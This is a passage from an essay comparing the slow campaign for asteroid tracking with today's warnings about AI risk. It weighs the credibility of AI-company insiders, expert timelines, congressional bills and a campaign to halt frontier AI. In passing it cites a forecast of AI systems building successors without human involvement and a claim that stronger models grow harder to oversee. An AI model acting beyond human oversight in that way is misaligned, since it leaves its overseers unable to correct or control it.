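Unlike the astronomers who warned about asteroids, who wanted telescopes, many of the people who warn about AI are building it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei has said there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". In September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with its call.

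On one view, this makes the warnings more believable. A person who stands to gain from a product has little reason to say it might kill people. The astronomers' remedy would fund their own work, while a slowdown would cost an AI company money and might lower the value of its employees' shares. Employees have also seen systems that nobody outside the company has tested.

Others find the warnings hard to take seriously because the companies keep building. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the attempt to create superintelligence to Russian roulette, which naturally raises the question of why anyone who believes that would keep building it. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, and a big company may not mind rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

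The usual answer is that the companies are in a race, so one that stopped alone would lose its place without making anyone safer. A company that sincerely believes this should want rules that bind its rivals too, and should accept some restraint in the meantime. Amodei's essay fits that description fairly well. He asked for coordination across the industry and between countries, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not other companies did the same. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity.

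The employees' letter is probably better evidence than a chief executive's speech, because an ordinary engineer gains little by advertising his employer's power. But it isn't a poll, since it doesn't show how many people refused to sign. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are also more likely to take jobs at these companies.

The political effect of a warning may not depend on whether people trust whoever gives it. Among the Oregon students, support for tracking asteroids was associated with trust, but distrust also seems to build support for regulating AI. Persily thinks executives' warnings about lost jobs and other risks added to a suspicion of technology companies that went back to social media. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws.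 A voter may therefore believe the companies when they say AI is dangerous but doubt their offers to police themselves, which helps anyone who wants regulation.

The asteroid campaign is a less useful guide to designing the rules for AI. NASA could ask Morrison and Shoemaker to plan the survey, but when lawmakers want expert help with AI, the best-informed people often work, or used to work, for the companies the rules would cover.

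### Eighteen years to spare

Eighteen years passed between the NASA advisers' retreat in 1980 and the start of a funded survey in 1998. Chapman found that a Harvard astronomer, Fletcher Watson, had written about the danger in 1941, 57 years before the survey began. In the late 1960s a class of engineering students at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were on course for Earth, but their study, in Chapman's words, "led nowhere".

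The delay carried very little risk. At the rate Morrison's committee used, the chance of a global catastrophe in those 18 years was about 1 in 28,000. The danger was the same in 1998 as in 1980, and waiting made the survey cheaper.

AI forecasts differ so widely that the same timetable could be adequate or useless. If the AI safety campaign began in the spring of 2023, when Tegmark was arguing for a six-month pause, an eighteen-year timetable would end in 2041.

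If the slower forecasts are right, that might be soon enough. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI will outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median forecaster with a strong record expected it in 2047. Advocates who got their program in 2041 would then have six to nine years left. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

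If the faster forecasts are right, 2041 is about 13 years too late. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies sell AI, and OpenAI's date is a target rather than a neutral forecast. Neither date is a prediction of catastrophe. But if they are even roughly right, the most important decisions will come while Trump is president, since his term runs until January 2029.

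Politicians have moved faster on AI than they did on asteroids. Morrison briefed congressional staff in June 1989, and the House committee took 15 months to ask NASA for two studies. Lieu and Moran had a bill ready within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and theirs was still in committee four months later.

Waiting is also likely to make the work harder. Purser says that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. But evidence about how AI systems behave accumulates each year, and a law written too early may regulate the wrong thing.

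In December 2026 Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The campaign, which will cost at least $1 million, is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, argues that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. But the same slow Congress would first have to agree to the halt, as would a president who has refused to slow down.
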